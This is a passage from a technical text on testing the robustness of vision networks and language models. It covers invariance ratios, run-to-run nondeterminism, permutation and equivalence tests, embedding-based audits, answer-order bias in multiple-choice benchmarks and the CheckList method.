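A tester with access to the network's internal units can also find where the invariance arises. Quiroga and colleagues arrange each unit's responses in a table with a row for every image and a column for every transformation. If the values in a row are nearly equal, the transformations barely affect the unit's response to that image. In their experiments with convolutional networks, the pattern of invariance hardly depended on the random starting weights, but it changed with the dataset and the transformation. A developer therefore can't assume that a network that is invariant to rotations on one dataset will be invariant to them on another.

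Any measure of how much the output moves depends on the scale of the scores, and a network that hardly responds to anything looks very invariant. Petrini and colleagues proposed a solution in 2021. They compare the response to a small smooth deformation τ with the response to random noise η that changes the pixels by the same distance:

R = average of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

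Suppose a deformation and a noise pattern each change an image by a distance of 5. If the deformation moves the output by 0.2 and the noise moves it by 2, the ratio of the squared output changes is 0.04/4, or 0.01. The network is then much less sensitive to deformation than to other changes of the same size. Rescaling the outputs doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

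This ratio is lower in networks with lower test error. In the thesis that covers this work, Petrini reports that convolutional networks become more invariant to deformations during training, while fully connected networks (where every unit receives all of the previous layer's outputs) become less so. These results fit Bruna and Mallat's argument that a good representation should change little under small deformations, but the correlation between the ratio and test error does not show that a lower ratio causes lower error.

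The ratio is also unsuitable as a requirement because it falls whether the network becomes less sensitive to deformation or more sensitive to noise. If noise moves the output by 20 instead of 2, the ratio drops from 0.01 to 0.0001 even though the response to deformation is unchanged. A specification should therefore limit the two responses separately and use the ratio only to compare networks.

The networks tested in this section are several years old, and their flip rates do not apply to current vision models or to models that answer questions about images in words. However, *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern networks still struggled with small realistic image transformations. A tester can run the one-pixel and quarter-turn tests on any newer model, since both need only its outputs.

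## Language models, whose outputs vary from run to run

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore give different answers. If a tester rewords a question and gets a different answer, one run of each wording can't show whether the rewording caused the change.

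At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, but answers still vary. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes this to hardware rounding. Intermediate values differ slightly between runs, so a different token occasionally becomes the most likely, and the rest of the text is generated from it. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) repeated identical runs at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), these tests covered five models and eight tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

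### Stability as equality of distributions

Let D(x) be the probability distribution of the model's answers to the prompt x. For every perturbation T in the set, the two requirements become:

- Stability at x: D(T(x)) = D(x)
- Sensitivity requirement at x, with tolerance δ: d(D(T(x)), D(x)) ≤ δ

For short answers, a simple choice of d is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability. If the model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, and a paraphrase lowers "yes" to 60%, the distance is ½ · (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. A deterministic network has only one possible output for each input, so the first condition reduces to the ordinary definition of stability.

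A model can meet this requirement and still be unreliable. If it answers every prompt "yes" or "no" with equal probability, it is perfectly stable because those probabilities never change, but its answers to the same prompt can differ between runs. A tester who also wants repeated runs to agree has to require that separately.

### Why a test needs a baseline

Suppose a tester asks a model 500 questions, paraphrases each one, and finds that 12% of the answers differ. If asking the original questions twice gives a baseline of 10% disagreement, only 2 percentage points can be attributed to the paraphrasing. The standard error of that difference is also about 2 points if the two comparisons use separate runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 3,800 questions.

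Repeating only the original prompt can mislead too. Suppose the model answers a question "yes" 70% of the time, and its paraphrase "yes" every time. Two runs of the original disagree 42% of the time, but a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase disagree only 30% of the time. The paraphrase seems to have reduced the disagreement, although it moved the distribution by 30 points. The tester therefore has to repeat the paraphrase as well and subtract the average of the two baselines. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of answer i before and after the change, then

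disagreement between prompts − average baseline = ½ · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

which is zero only if the distributions are equal. Here it is 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09.

The formula also shows that a small excess can result from a large shift. For yes/no questions, a true excess of 2 points could mean that 2% of the questions switch completely from one answer to the other, or that the probability of answering yes shifts by 14 percentage points on every question.

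### The permutation test

Suppose a tester runs a yes/no prompt 20 times and its paraphrase 20 times. The original gets 18 "yes" answers and the paraphrase 11, a difference of 35 percentage points. A permutation test then works as follows:

1. Pool the 40 answers.
2. Shuffle them and deal them into two groups of 20, ignoring which prompt each answer came from.
3. Compute the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the groups.
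4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 differences.
5. Count those of at least 35 points in either direction, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

If 30 shuffles reach 35 points, the p-value is 3.1%. As in the test with random quarter-turns, every split is equally likely if the two distributions are equal. The runs must be independent, which they aren't if the provider stores an answer and returns it again. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies a permutation test to the probabilities of only the first token to detect whether a provider has changed its model.

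The tester needs an equivalence test to show that the distributions are close, and this takes many more runs. If the tolerance is 10 percentage points and the model gives a particular answer half the time, the tester must run each prompt about 540 times for a perfectly stable model to have a 90% chance of passing.

### What counts as the same answer

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question about a medicine: "Take 5 mg daily", "The dose is 5 mg a day" and "Take 50 mg daily". A tester who compares exact strings will count all three as different, but one who extracts the dose and compares only that will count the first two as the same. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, may well give the first and third answers the most similar lists because they share almost all their words.

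Exact comparison doesn't work for long answers. If any two runs of the original prompt already differ somewhere, the baseline rate of difference is 100% and no paraphrase can raise it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) instead counts how many substitutions would make two texts match. This worked well for detecting that a provider had compressed, watermarked or retrained a model, but it is a poor choice for a paraphrase test because it counts harmless differences in wording as changes.

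With multiple-choice questions, the extracted answer is a single letter, so answers are trivial to compare, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. To get the letter, the tester can either take the one with the highest probability as the first token or read the answer the model writes out. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that, when the two methods disagree, the written answers are more robust to reordering the options.

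### Auditing free text

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, extended the permutation test to long answers. Their program draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one, and uses embeddings to score the similarity of pairs of answers. The scores form two sets: P₀ compares the original answers with one another, and P₁ compares original answers with perturbed ones. The test statistic is the distance between the two sets, by default the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they have the same distribution. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the answers and recomputes both sets. Shuffling the scores directly would be wrong because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

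In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. None of the medical roles significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while two of the other roles did so for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models don't show this pattern and are less robust. This is true of Gemma-2-9B, whose answers changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the others. But Llama-3.1-8B showed the expected pattern more clearly than GPT-4, as its answers changed significantly for three of the other roles and none of the medical ones.

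A second experiment compares harmless changes to a prompt with informative ones. In prompts about heart disease risk, a new patient name should not affect the advice, but a new cholesterol level that moves the patient into another risk group should. A good model has a high detection rate for informative changes and a low one for harmless changes. Phi-3 performed best when the allowed false detection rate was 1%, and Mistral-7B performed best at 5%.

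Rauba and colleagues also repeated the role experiment with other distances and embeddings, and the conclusions changed. The table gives the number of roles with a significant effect.

| Choice | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: Jensen–Shannon | 0 | 2 |
| Distance: Wasserstein | 0 | 3 |
| Distance: energy, with cosine similarity | 4 | 4 |
| Embedding: Ada (OpenAI) | 0 | 3 |
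| Embedding: Jasper, Stella or Kalm | 4 | 4 |
| Word overlap: BLEU | 1 | 3 |
| Word overlap: ROUGE-L | 0 | 1 |

The paper describes the significance of the effects as fairly consistent across distance measures, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. The effect sizes agree better, since the comedian and child roles usually rank near the top. "Act as a doctor" probably changes the wording a little, and only some versions of the test are powerful enough to detect it. A significant result does not show whether such a change is small enough to accept, so an auditor should decide in advance how large a distance is acceptable.

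The comparison of P₀ with P₁ can also miss a change in the answers. Suppose the original answers recommend surgery half the time and radiation half the time, and the perturbed answers always recommend surgery. Original answers agree with each other half the time and with perturbed answers half the time, so the two sets of similarity scores look the same. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that their test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores. Adding the similarities among the perturbed answers, as in the formula with two baselines, would reveal the change in this example.

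They call the work conceptual and ask for clearer guidance on choosing distances and embeddings. The test also lost power on long prompts. No role had a significant effect at 800 or 900 tokens.

### Reordering the options of a question

The four options of a multiple-choice question can be ordered in 24 ways, and the reorderings form a group. Unlike most rotations of an image, reordering is exact, because the text of each option stays the same and the tester can undo the change. The chosen content should be invariant and the chosen letter equivariant, so if "Paris" moves from B to D, a model that answered "B" should now answer "D". A model that always answers "A" has an invariant letter, but the content it chooses changes whenever another option moves into first place. For a model that samples, the probability of choosing "Paris" should be the same in all 24 orders.

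Some multiple-choice questions allow only some orderings of their answer options, because an option such as "both A and B" changes its meaning when the others move. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, keeps the fourth option in place and uses all six orderings of the other three.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) scores consistency as the share of the 24 orders of four options in which the model chooses its most common option. A model that always answers "A" gets 6/24, or 25%, the lowest possible score. But a model that ignores the order and picks the same option in 75% of runs would score only about 75%, so this measure also needs a baseline from repeated runs with the order fixed.

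Zheng and colleagues (2024) defined selection bias as a model's preference for certain option letters. According to *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), Zheng and colleagues traced it mainly to a built-in preference for the letter tokens. Their correction, PriDe, estimates this preference from reordered versions of a few questions and divides it out of the model's answer probabilities on the rest.

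Ok and colleagues show that common bias scores mix two quantities. Suppose a tester asks every question in four rotated orders, so that each option appears once at each letter. A question whose chosen content never changes then contributes equally to all four letters. Only questions with flips can make the shares uneven, and so

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × standard deviation of letter shares among flipping questions

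For example, one model flips on 40% of questions and answers "A" on 40% of those, while another flips on 10% and answers "A" on 85% of those. If the rest of their answers are spread evenly over four options, both models answer "A" 31% of the time and get the same score, although the first flips four times as often.

In tests of 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks, correcting for models' preference for certain answer letters mainly evened out how often they chose each letter. It removed almost no flips, meaning changes of answer when the options were reordered. Combining the results from each order and its reverse removed about a third of the flipping questions, in part because models then chose the same wrong option every time. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. A question that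 flips is answered wrongly in at least one order, so with K options and an average accuracy of A over the K rotations, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A).

The limit that accuracy places on the flip rate matters for the strongest results. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) reordered the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after, and equivalence tests put the change within 2 percentage points for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With five options and 98.8% accuracy, the flip rate can be at most 6%, so the test could hardly have found a large effect. *Bits or permutations?* reports a similar result from Tamba, who tested four commercial models on every answer order in 2026 and could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%.

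Ku also asked each question five times without reordering, which provides a baseline. For a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, 30% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right after reordering. Without reordering, the same model gave five identical answers to only 35% of the questions. For each of the other questions, at least four of the ten pairs of answers must differ, so two runs on the same input disagree at least 26% of the time on average. Run-to-run variation therefore explains most of the 30%, and possibly all of it.

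Reordering can have a larger effect on harder questions. On *FREAK*, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 42.7% over the six orders but answered only 33.0% of questions correctly in all six. Chance also contributes to this gap. A model that gets a question right in 80% of runs, whatever the order, gets it right in all six runs only 26% of the time. In *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from photographs, reordering moved the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by up to 5.0 points on one task, while overall accuracy stayed within 1.4 points for all three models tested.

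Randomizing the order in every run avoids the need for repeats, because a model that ignores position must then choose each position equally often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) did this with questions of judgement. On two-option questions about arms control, a Gemini model chose the second option 49.9% of the time, a Claude model 54.7% and a GPT model 61.8%. Moving an option from first to second place therefore raised the GPT model's chance of choosing it by an average of 23.6 percentage points. In another set of two-option questions, none of the three models had a significant preference for either position.

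### CheckList

The typo, web-address and added-phrase tests in the draft of Part 3 come from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software testing. The tester draws up a grid with language abilities, such as handling negation or names, as rows and three types of test as columns:

- A minimum functionality test checks simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative.
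- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame" to a complaint, and expects the output to respond accordingly. Many of these are one-sided requirements.

The last two types need no labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied them to commercial sentiment analysis services, using tweets to airlines. The table gives the failure rates.

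| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Add random web addresses and user names | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

The first three rows are invariance tests, in which a case fails only if the label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. A change from 52% positive to 47% positive would pass even if it flipped the label. The same case would fail ISO's version of the typo test, in which the tester only observes whether the output changes. A failure rate from CheckList is therefore not directly comparable with a threshold set under the draft's wording.

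The method also helped people find faults. Microsoft's team had already tested its service extensively but found many new bugs in a session of about five hours with it. In a study with 18 practitioners, those who had the list of abilities and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests in two hours and found 6.2 bugs worth fixing, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 bugs for those who had neither.

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues tested classification services and counted one prediction per text. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies their method to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. If such a model samples its answers, a 10% failure rate on typos needs to be compared with how often its answers change when the same text is run again, as in a paraphrase test.

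### Does the change preserve the meaning?

It is often unclear whether a change to a text leaves the correct answer the same. Swapping two neighbouring characters turns "causal" into "casual", "united" into "untied", and a dose of 12 mg into 21 mg. A model that changes its answer after such a swap may be right to do so. Paraphrasing can also change the correct answer. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' invariance tests replaces "the nightmare continues" with "our nightmare continues", which does not change the sentiment but would matter if the question were who had the problem.

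In CheckList, a language model suggests words to fill a gap in a sentence, and a tester sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists. Ribeiro and colleagues used some suggestions without filtering them, and restricted some substitutions to synonyms from a dictionary database. Neither sorting the words nor restricting them to synonyms guarantees that the finished sentence keeps its meaning.

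If 8% of the paraphrases change the correct answer, a model that answers everything correctly will fail 8% of the test, so a measured failure rate of 9% could be mostly due to invalid paraphrases. The tester can estimate the share of invalid paraphrases by asking people whether both versions in a random sample of pairs have the same correct answer, without showing them the model's answers. If they accept all 200 pairs in a sample, the 95% upper bound on the invalid share is about 1.5%, which is low enough for the tester to interpret a failure rate of 9%.

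A second language model could judge the pairs more cheaply, but it needs testing too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that models used as judges favoured certain positions in a list of possible scores, and that these positions differed from model to model. People should therefore check at least a sample of the judge's decisions, especially for pairs on which the tested model changed its answer.
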